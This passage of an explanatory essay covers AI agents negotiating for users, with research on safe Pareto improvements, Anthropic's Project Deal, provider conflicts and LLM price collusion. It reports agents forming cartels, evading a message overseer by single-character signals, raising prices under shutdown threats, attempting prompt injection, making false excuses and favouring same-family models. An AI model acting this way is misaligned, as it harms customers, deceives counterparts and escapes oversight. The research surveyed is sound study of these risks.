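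Adding a clause that cancels a commitment if the demands clash may not be enough. If the landlord's agent knows that the tenants' commitment contains such a clause, it can make a high demand and wait for them to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to leave the clause out. Agents on either side may even stop receiving news of the other side's commitments, as DiGiovanni notes in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. If the landlord's agent does this, the tenants gain nothing by committing early.

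Agents that can inspect each other's programs don't necessarily avoid this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, although it can also let agents verify cooperative commitments.

### Making failure cheaper without changing the bargaining

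A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal is. The usual method is to make failed negotiations less harmful while the agents keep bargaining as if nothing had changed.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send an army to claim the desert or hold back. If both commissions send armies, there is a war, and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1.

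The two governments can instead tell their commissions not to raise an army. Each commission may then claim the desert only by sending its country's leader, and must treat a double claim as being as bad as war. The commissions work with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both claim the desert, their leaders meet there instead of their armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The pretence is necessary because commissions that considered a double claim harmless might always claim the desert. Each government must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since otherwise one country could invade.

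*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One user gets 3 points from the first time slot and 1 from the second, the other user gets the reverse, and a third slot gives each of them 1. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. Their programs could first work out whether they would clash and, if so, switch to the third slot. Each user gets 1 point from this fallback, the same as from conceding, so it doesn't reward stubbornness. Under certain assumptions about what each side expects of the other's program, both sides prefer to allow such a fallback.

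This guarantee would do little for the tenants if only the rent were in dispute. Conceding everything would mean paying $2,200, which is no better for them than moving. A fallback no better than conceding could replace a ruinous lawsuit with a walkout, but it couldn't keep the tenants in their apartments.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a stranger solution that could work. If the demands clash, the tenants still sign leases, but both sides pay an outside investor everything they gain by avoiding the walkout. A clash then leaves them as badly off as a walkout would, so their agents have no reason to bargain differently. The investor buys the right to these payments in advance. If he expects a clash with a probability of 10%, the right is worth 10% of $504,000 to him, or $50,400, which the two sides share whether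 or not their demands clash.

The scheme works only if the investor can't influence the talks, neither side makes other commitments before the sale, and the price stays hidden until the end. If the landlord's brother bought the right, for example, he would profit from a breakdown in the talks. The tenants would also need enough cash to pay the investor.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements more common and larger. But the players often preferred different improvements and had to bargain over which one to adopt, and payments made this bargaining harder.

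A *surrogate goal* applies the same principle to threats. Suppose the landlord threatens to spend $5,000 on a smear campaign against the bloc's organiser. Her agent could care as much about stopping him from burning $5,000 in cash as about stopping the campaign. He could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to himself. If the agent refuses and he carries out this threat, the organiser is not harmed.

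Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models such a goal and tested them on 101 threats. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Additional training and a method using three separate prompts both made the models respond to threats to burn money almost exactly as they would to ordinary threats. The three prompts told the model to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation without seeing the original. This method also had fewer side effects than training. When someone was burning money without making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% after additional training.

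The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. A real agent could also call a lawyer or answer the smear campaign, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

Even if the technique works, both sides have to want to use it. As DiGiovanni explains, the landlord's agent might demand more once a breakdown in negotiations would be less harmful. The tenants' agents could therefore agree to a fallback on the condition that the landlord's agent demands the same as it would have otherwise. But to check this, they would have to know what it would have demanded without the fallback, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a short program.

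## Whether an agent serves the person it bargains for

In the examples so far, each agent has mostly bargained as its user would have wanted. People who hire somebody to bargain for them can't count on this. Suppose an estate agent earns a 2% commission, and another month of haggling would raise the price of an apartment by $10,000. The owner would gain $9,800 and the estate agent only $200, so the estate agent may well recommend the first decent offer. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. It arises when an agent's interests differ from the principal's (here the owner's) and the principal can't see how hard the agent tried.

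A personal agent earns no commission itself, but it may still serve its user poorly if it misunderstands them, if its provider makes money from the other side, or if the other side's agent bargains better. The user often can't tell from the result. A tenant whose agent settles for a rent of $1,610 never learns that the landlord would have accepted $1,570.

### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent and put the agents into an office chat channel, where for a week they posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting their users.

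Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. They didn't know which market was real, or that some agents were weaker, until they filled in a survey.

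| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item when the seller has Opus | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when the buyer has Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |

The average price was about $20, so each of the price differences is roughly an eighth of that. Some individual differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several interested agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for it and got $35.

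Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is about twice the effect Anthropic estimates for the same item, so part of it is probably due to the buyers choosing different things. Even the same-item estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were also better at picking whom to deal with. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and they had little reason to cheat one another.

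The people with weaker agents hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. This is surprising because the survey showed everyone their results from all four markets, whereas people outside an experiment don't see the deal that a better agent would have made.

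Still, 28 people are too few to show that users don't care. If 60% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample of this size would usually fail to detect that preference.

### What the agents knew and what their users told them

The interviews for Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm there, but a landlord might believe a similar claim from a tenant's agent.

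A second Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), measured this kind of knowledge. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and let an agent trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books. When the books were compared in pairs, the agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as their users did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

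Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But an agent that predicted a tenant's preferences equally well would be wrong about four in ten of her choices between two things, such as a lower rent and a repaired lift. The company concluded that the book market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and much less because of how they traded. A personal agent that reads its user's mail should have more information about her than one that has chatted with her for five minutes, though nobody has measured how much more.

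Users can also tell their agents how to bargain, but this made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

In Project Swap, half of the 201 agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus brought a gain six times as large. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that some of the cooperative agents took a less suitable book so that nobody would go home without one.

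Ruthlessness may backfire in other settings. Realtid reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School had AI agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations, for example over jobs and leases, and that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. Anthropic notes that its results on instructions conflict somewhat with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which outcomes varied more when people wrote prompts for their agents than when they bargained with each other directly.

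If the model matters more than the prompt, people can get a better deal by paying for a better agent. Vaccaro points out that strong agents could help people who could never afford a representative, or widen the gap if mainly the rich can use them. A bloc has the advantage of being able to split the cost. If the best agent cost $200 a month, 60 tenants could each pay $3.33 a month to have it bargain with their landlord, who can already afford the full price on his own.

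### People, language models and a statistical program in one game

Better total results don't show that an agent is loyal. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and software play the same trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents each to everyone. Chips of any other colour are worth between 10 cents and $1 each, and players know only their own values. Each player proposes three trades, which the other two can accept or refuse.

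First, 216 people played for real money. Then two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a Bayesian program played games with the same starting conditions. The Bayesian program begins with all the values the chips could have for the other players. Whenever somebody accepts or refuses a trade, it discards the values that don't fit that decision. On its own turn, it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, given the chance that somebody accepts.

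The Bayesian programs achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, the language models reached up to 62% and people 59%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but the other players often refused them. GPT-4o made modest proposals that left much of the gain to the other players, who usually accepted. The Bayesian programs asked for a lot and were often refused.

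The combined gain from a trade can hide a bad deal for one user. Suppose five blue chips are worth $1 in total to their owner and $4.50 to another player, and each green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If the owner sells the blue chips for three green chips, she gains $0.50 and the buyer gains $3. If she sells them for eight, she gains $3 and the buyer gains $0.50. The combined gain is $3.50 either way.

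Each type of player played only against its own type, so a model that gave a lot away also received a lot from the others. Against the Bayesian program, GPT-4o would probably have given away more than it got back, but the study didn't test this. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones may bargain harder.

### Shops that mislead the shopper's agent

A seller's agent may get a better deal by manipulating what the buyer's agent reads rather than by bargaining better. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides commands in a text so that a language model follows them as if they came from its user. NDTV Profit reports that one agent in Vaccaro's negotiations tried this to get confidential information from the other side. If it worked on a tenant's agent, the landlord could learn the highest rent the tenant would pay.

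On a shopping platform, sellers write the descriptions that an agent reads, and the platform decides which offers come first. Both the descriptions and the ranking can cost the user money, and they can reinforce each other. Suppose a washing machine costs every seller $450. An honest seller offers it for $500. Another charges $600 and describes it in a way that makes agents mistake it for a better model. The platform auctions the top place in its list, and agents usually buy whatever is there. The second seller makes $150 on each sale before paying for the place, compared with the honest seller's $50, so it can bid more.

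The honest seller can bid at most $50 per sale for the top place, its whole margin. The misleading seller can bid up to $150, so it wins. If a second seller starts misleading too, the two bid against each other until nearly the whole $150 goes to the platform. The platform hasn't deceived anybody itself, but it earns more if it doesn't check the descriptions too closely.

The amounts are invented, but they show why an agent needs more than one defence. If it reads 50 offers instead of the first five, the ranking matters less, but it also sees more descriptions written to mislead it. If it ignores the descriptions, it has to rely more on the ranking. A simulation can measure how often an agent falls for a particular trick, but it is a poor guide to what users would lose in a real market, because sellers drop tricks that stop working and look for new ones.

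### What the provider earns

Companies will compete to "design, deploy, and monetize agents", as Shahidi and colleagues put it, and the user's subscription is only one source of revenue. At $20 a month, a subscriber brings in $240 a year. A rental website that paid the agent's provider $300 for every lease signed through the agent would be worth more to the provider than the tenant's subscription. The agent could earn this money without lying, by putting the website's apartments first or dwelling on how tiring it would be to keep looking.

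Muse and dots ask their users before sensitive steps, which should protect them from such steering, but users who rely on the agent's own summary may approve whatever it recommends. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* ("Analysts made the decision the AI agent was pushing them toward in 86% of cases") describes an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional data analysts used a Claude agent in a study for a fictional farming cooperative and had to choose four times between two defensible methods. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would argue for, and Anthropic forbade it to mislead the analysts.

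The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% said the arguments came from the agent. Anthropic had deliberately made the agent's preferences strong. The analysts who worked with it were also faster and made fewer serious mistakes. Most tenants would be easier to persuade than experts choosing methods in their own field.

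A provider can also have customers on both sides of a negotiation. OpenAI sells dots to consumers and Presence to companies, so a tenant and her landlord could both have agents from OpenAI. OpenAI would then have both parties' reservation prices on its machines. Nothing suggests that it would pass them on, but the landlord's company may well pay OpenAI far more than the tenant does.

### How agents could settle at their users' expense

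Even without pressure from a provider, two agents may reach a deal that neither user would have chosen. A developer can easily check whether an agent has closed a deal, but not whether a better deal was possible. Training that rewards closed deals will tend to produce agents that give in too early. If both the tenant's and the landlord's agents have this tendency, they may quickly settle on a rent of $1,600 and leave out repairs to the lift, even though the landlord would have made them and the tenant cared more about them than about the rent.

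Agents that often deal with each other could also trade one user's interests for another's. Two lawyers who meet every week may be tempted to do the same, with one giving way in today's case and expecting a favour in the next. Suppose an agent serves the tenants of apartments 12 and 40. The landlord offers to forgive $800 of apartment 40's debt if apartment 12 drops a $500 claim over mould. If the agent accepts, its users are $300 better off in total, but the tenant in apartment 12 has unknowingly given up $500 for a neighbour's benefit.

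Agents may also favour models from their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how considerately five models treat other AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. If this carried over to bargaining, a landlord might get better terms by finding out which model the tenants' agents use and choosing the same one. If both agents favoured each other equally, their concessions might cancel out, but the landlord could instruct his agent to make none.

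The study didn't test bargaining, and it could measure only considerate-looking behaviour, not its cause. Opus 4.8 helped less when helping meant giving up more, so the effect may shrink when real money is at stake. But Opus 4.8 showed more consideration when the other model expressed distress, which a landlord's agent could easily fake.

If a bloc's agents all run on one model, they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose 60 agents advise their users on an offer that is too low, and each has a 30% chance of recommending it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half of them recommend the offer is less than one in a thousand, but if they all make the same mistakes, there is a 30% chance that all 60 recommend it. The tenants might then take the unanimous advice as strong evidence that the offer is good, even though it is no stronger evidence than one agent's advice.

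The landlord could also prepare for such a bloc by subscribing to the same agent, posing as a tenant, and testing offers until he found the least generous one it recommends. The tenants' easiest defence is to ask another company's model for a second opinion before accepting an offer, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

### Agent advocates and duties of loyalty

One way to reduce these conflicts is to let users choose who supplies their agent. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argued in a 2025 position paper that people should have their own *agent advocates* instead of relying on the platforms' agents. An advocate gives up the commissions a platform agent could earn, so its user probably has to pay more for it unless someone else, such as a city, covers the cost. Even a loyal advocate may bargain badly. A tenant could do worse with an advocate that runs on Haiku, a weaker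 model, than with an agent that runs on Opus and whose provider takes a small commission.

Lawmakers could also impose a *duty of loyalty*. Human agents generally owe one already, which means they have to act for their principal's benefit and may not take secret payments from the other side or use the principal's confidential information against him. An AI system can't owe legal duties, so the duty would have to bind its provider. A provider that ranked apartments by commission without telling its users would break the law even if the users were happy with their apartments.

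Since users rarely notice a bad deal, somebody else has to look for breaches. A regulator could borrow the method of Project Deal and send the same thousand requests to an agent twice, once with a commission attached to certain apartments and once without. If the agent recommended those apartments more often when its provider earned a commission on them, the regulator would have good evidence of disloyalty. This would work only if the agent couldn't tell it was being tested.

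Loyalty doesn't help much if the agent is incompetent. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who have to seek the best available price for their customers and pass a licensing exam. They suggest that agents may need similar requirements, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The ranking of pairs in Project Swap could serve as such a test, but it would take too long for a single user. She would have to compare about a hundred pairs to tell an agent that is right 61% of the time from one that guesses. A testing body could instead spread the comparisons over many users and certify the model.

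A duty of loyalty can also work against the bloc. If the landlord offers the tenant in apartment 40 her old rent for signing alone, her agent has to tell her, because hiding the offer would serve her neighbours at her expense. She might then leave the bloc. If the tenants want to prevent such departures, their agents should explain the risk before anyone joins, so that each tenant knowingly agrees to be bound. An agent can still report an offer faithfully if a separate program prevents it from signing. Loyalty to the user doesn't protect outsiders, since an agent that serves a paving contractor well may find a cartel for him to join.

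### Rules for conflicts of interest

Legal ethics rules generally forbid a lawyer to bargain for both a landlord and a tenant unless both give informed consent. Applying the same rule to each AI provider as a whole would block many negotiations between AI agents. If three providers each had a third of the market and people chose among them independently, both sides would have the same provider in a third of all negotiations. A landlord with 60 tenants would almost certainly share a provider with some of them.

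A more practical rule would require the provider to keep the two sides' data separate and to tell both users that it supplies both agents. Separating the data matters more, since a tenant who learns about the conflict can do little except switch agents. The enclaves described earlier could keep the provider from reading either side's limit, but they wouldn't prevent it from training its models to favor its largest customers.

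Another rule fits the bloc closely. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who settles several clients' claims together must tell each client what the others will get, then obtain each client's signed consent. Under the same rule, the tenant in apartment 12 would have to agree before her agent gave up her claim over the mould. But everyone in the building would also learn from the disclosure that apartment 40 is behind with the rent. A group could perhaps disclose the amounts without the names, although neighbours can often guess who is who in a building of 100 apartments.

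### Anthropic's consultation with law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers push for a client in a negotiation while respecting a reasonable outcome for the other side. According to Realtid, Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. NDTV Profit reported that the company is looking for what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents that might haggle over a purchase, settle a dispute with customer service or get their users a better salary.

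One idea is a document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. This would help with a gap in the existing protocols, since apartment 40's agent could check what apartment 12's agent is allowed to promise. The version the landlord sees would have to leave out the highest rent the tenant would pay.

Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. The agents in Project Deal never did, and Anthropic stresses that this isn't how agents should work in the real world. Another open question is how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Suppose a deal with an honest agent gains a user $100 on average, and a deal with a dishonest one costs her $500. If the agent can't tell them apart, it should deal with everyone when fewer than one in six are dishonest,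 and with nobody when more than that are.

Lawyers' rules allow some bluffing, but it isn't obvious that they suit AI agents. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to lie about an important fact, such as whether the lift has passed its inspection. They usually don't treat a claim about the most a client would pay as a statement of fact, because lawyers expect each other to bluff about it. Under this rule, an agent could tell the landlord that the tenant's limit is $1,600 when it is really $1,650.

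The landlord may not know that agents do this, though, especially if he bargains without one. Agents could instead refuse to name any limit. That would cost the tenant little if the landlord's agent also refused, but she might lose money against an agent from a company with looser rules.

Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, asks who should set such rules. For now, the providers largely set them. Anthropic has its own interest in the answer because it is preparing to go public, AI agents are central to its strategy, and its customers include both companies and the people who bargain with them.

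## What experiments show about agents forming cartels

Since 2024, researchers have put language models into simulated markets to see whether agents told to earn as much as possible fix prices with each other, even when nobody has asked them to. Most of these agents act for sellers.

### Two sellers that can't talk

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms whose products cost $1 to make. In each of 300 periods, each agent chose a price, then learned its rival's price and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't send messages and didn't know how many customers a given price would attract. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or how to respond to a rival.

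The experiment's two benchmarks are the competitive price, $1.47, and the monopoly price, $1.92. When both firms charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, which economists call a *Nash equilibrium*. When both charge $1.92, they earn as much as possible together, about $34 each per period with the demand that Fish and colleagues assumed. If one firm then cuts its price to $1.60, it earns about $41 and its rival only $17. So high prices usually last only if something keeps the firms from undercutting each other.

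The GPT-4 agents consistently settled on prices above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions they earned close to the monopoly profit. When Fish and colleagues repeated that version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79. Each firm's profit averaged $27.19, about halfway between the competitive profit of $22.29 and the monopoly profit of $33.75.

Calvano and colleagues had already found high prices in the same market in 2020, with much simpler learning programs. But those programs were easy for competitors to exploit and needed long training, whereas a language model can set prices from the first day.

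Sellers can also avoid competition by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents with several products chose how much of each product to sell, and they divided the market among themselves without exchanging messages.

### Whether agents punish a price cut

A high price doesn't prove there is a cartel, because a model that misjudges its market may also charge too much. In a cartel, a member that undercuts the others can expect them to punish it, usually by cutting their own prices.

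Fish and colleagues found signs that their agents punished rivals for cutting prices. The agents lowered their own prices after a rival did, and the reaction faded over several periods. Their written plans sometimes mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers reset the market to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

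However, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a firm not trying to punish anyone also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does, because that is the most profitable response. They therefore copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other agent's next price in the two versions. If both sellers charge $1.81 and one cuts its price to $1.63, a firm maximising its current profit would lower its own price by 5 to 8 cents, so a firm that matches the full 18-cent cut is going well beyond that response.

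Of the nine prompted agents in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' instructions punished price cuts. It matched the cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. The other agents' high prices came mostly from crude rules. For example, some agents' prices moved closer to or further from the competitive price when Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, even though this changes nothing about the market. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

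Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. What it learned depended on its training partner:

- Against copies of itself, it learned to add about 50 cents to its cost, which is close to the competitive price, and to ignore its rival.
- Against a program that copied its last price, it learned to charge roughly the monopoly price, but never to punish.
- Against a program that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

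Tran and Yu paired the second agent with a copy of itself, and did the same with the third. Both pairs earned nearly the full cartel profit, but only the third agent punished a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs. An observer who saw only prices and profits couldn't have told the two pairs apart.

### Whether stronger models compete harder

In a simulated financial market, Tran and Yu at the University of Massachusetts found that GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly the amount expected under competition. AI developers would benefit from such evidence that their best models price competitively, since companies could then use the models with less legal risk.

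The other results don't support a general rule. In the same market, the smaller GPT-5.4-nano in its reasoning mode traded even less than a cartel would, though it didn't punish a rival that traded more. GPT-5.2 priced well above the competitive level at its "high" reasoning setting. Fish and colleagues received support from research programmes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but report that models from all three companies tend to charge too much, to varying degrees.

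### How the profit instruction changes prices

Fish and colleagues told all their pricing agents to make money, but the wording of the instructions affected the prices the agents set. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. With either version, GPT-4 confirmed this whenever the researchers asked. Yet the agents with the second version charged clearly less, averaging $1.69, which is still well above the competitive price of $1.47.

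When Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the second version to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The instruction should have made undercutting more attractive, because the punishment comes later.

A stronger change to the goal did work in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and also competed without exchanging messages. Two agents with a long time horizon charged 22% more than the competitive price. Two that considered only immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 10% above it.

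Companies may unintentionally strengthen collusion when they tune their agents. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly revised the agents' prompts to increase the agents' profits. These agents colluded more steadily than agents with ordinary prompts, even in similar markets they had not been tuned for.

Collusion may also be hard to stop by changing the agents' goal afterwards. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) starts from markets in which agents already collude, then removes the incentive or replaces one of the partners, and reports that the collusion can persist. Every version continues from the same saved history, so differences between versions come from the change rather than from how the collusion began.

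### An auction with a private channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can talk to each other. Five agents sold metal in lots to five buyers' agents over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In each round, every seller named a price, every buyer made a bid, and the market matched the lowest prices with the highest bids. The sellers were instructed to maximize profit. In most versions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and the prompt included no suggestions for what to use it for.

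The first five rows of the table show GPT-4.1 sellers. In the last three rows, the buyers ran on a mixture of the two models.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with a threat from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |
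| Messages, all GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
| Messages, all Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |
| Messages, three GPT-4.1 and two Claude | $89.37 | $638 |

When the sellers could message each other, they planned to coordinate more often and asked for higher, more similar prices. But the buyers often refused to pay. Judging by their profits, the sellers made roughly 43 of a possible 150 sales with messaging and 79 without it. Messaging therefore seems to have hurt both sides, although Agrawal and colleagues ran only ten sessions of each kind, and the uncertainty ranges for prices and profits overlap.

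The CEO's threat to decommission any agent whose profit margins were too low had a larger effect than the channel. The average price rose by almost $6, while the channel alone had added less than $3. Collusion may not explain the whole increase, because an agent penalized for low margins but not for lost sales has a reason to keep its price high whatever the others do.

The overseer read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters. Prices then fell, though some sellers kept signalling with single characters, such as an arrow pointing down. When the CEO's threat was also in the prompt, the overseer had almost no effect on prices.

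Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, likewise found that communication strengthened collusion between two sellers. They ran their simulations in English and Portuguese, and the language influenced the results.

### Agents that are offered a secret advantage

The agents in these auctions were given the channel without a choice. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept one if they could refuse it. The experiments used two four-player games instead of a market. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples, which grow only if somebody keeps cleaning a river.

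Zeng and Rudzicz offered an agent one of two secret tools, either a channel to one other player or hints on how the two could beat the rest. They told the agent that using the tool was unfair to the others. The tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted it. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

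The refusals depended on how the offer was worded. When it described the same private channel neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 58% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offers. But when the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted it at most 16% of the time.

The researchers then removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, which made no difference to the eight open models. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always took the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The instruction therefore explains part of some models' behaviour, but others take the advantages they are offered even without it.

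Four small open models also played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners who had the channel challenged 31% of the claims they could have challenged, down from 98%. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Around three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance of the secret channel as a failure. That makes sense in a game where the channel exists to beat the other players, but it would be a poor standard for a tenant's agent. A private group chat for a building's tenants is also a secret channel that excludes the landlord, and an agent that refused to join it would be useless to them. The agent would have to judge what the group intends to do, and the neutral offer gave the models little information about that.

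### Price agreements between vending machines

The most lifelike experiments come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year. They order stock, set prices and can email each other. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened to shut down agents that earned less than the others, according to a set of notes titled *Andon Labs*.

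In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in this simulation and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. Claude World, an unofficial site, adds that the other members were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and that they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items.

Later Claude models did not become steadily less collusive. Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because a larger share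 of its emails were about coordination.

In the next round, in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which come from other developers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. Each drink cost the agents $1.50, so this reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and made its machine the cheapest on the street.

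Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and dividing the products among the sellers. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

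Counting price-fixing emails would overstate the harm to customers, because agents sometimes propose a cartel and then undercut it. The number of runs with a cartel doesn't reveal much about how long each cartel lasted. The simulation also can't show how much email contributed to the collusion, because the agents had both email and the profit instruction. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, although its results for Opus 4.8 were partly favourable.

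### Copies of the same model

Two copies of one model may choose the same high price because they reason alike, without any agreement. *Sticky Collusion* cites evidence that models from the same family more often make the same choice when they can't communicate. If collusion required similar models, customers would be fairly safe as long as sellers used different ones.

The vending machine experiment shows that agents that can talk to each other don't need to run on the same model to collude, since models from three developers reached an agreement. Agrawal and colleagues' results are less clear. Their mixed group of sellers charged less than a group that ran only on GPT-4.1 and slightly more than one that ran only on Claude, but it made the largest profit of the three.

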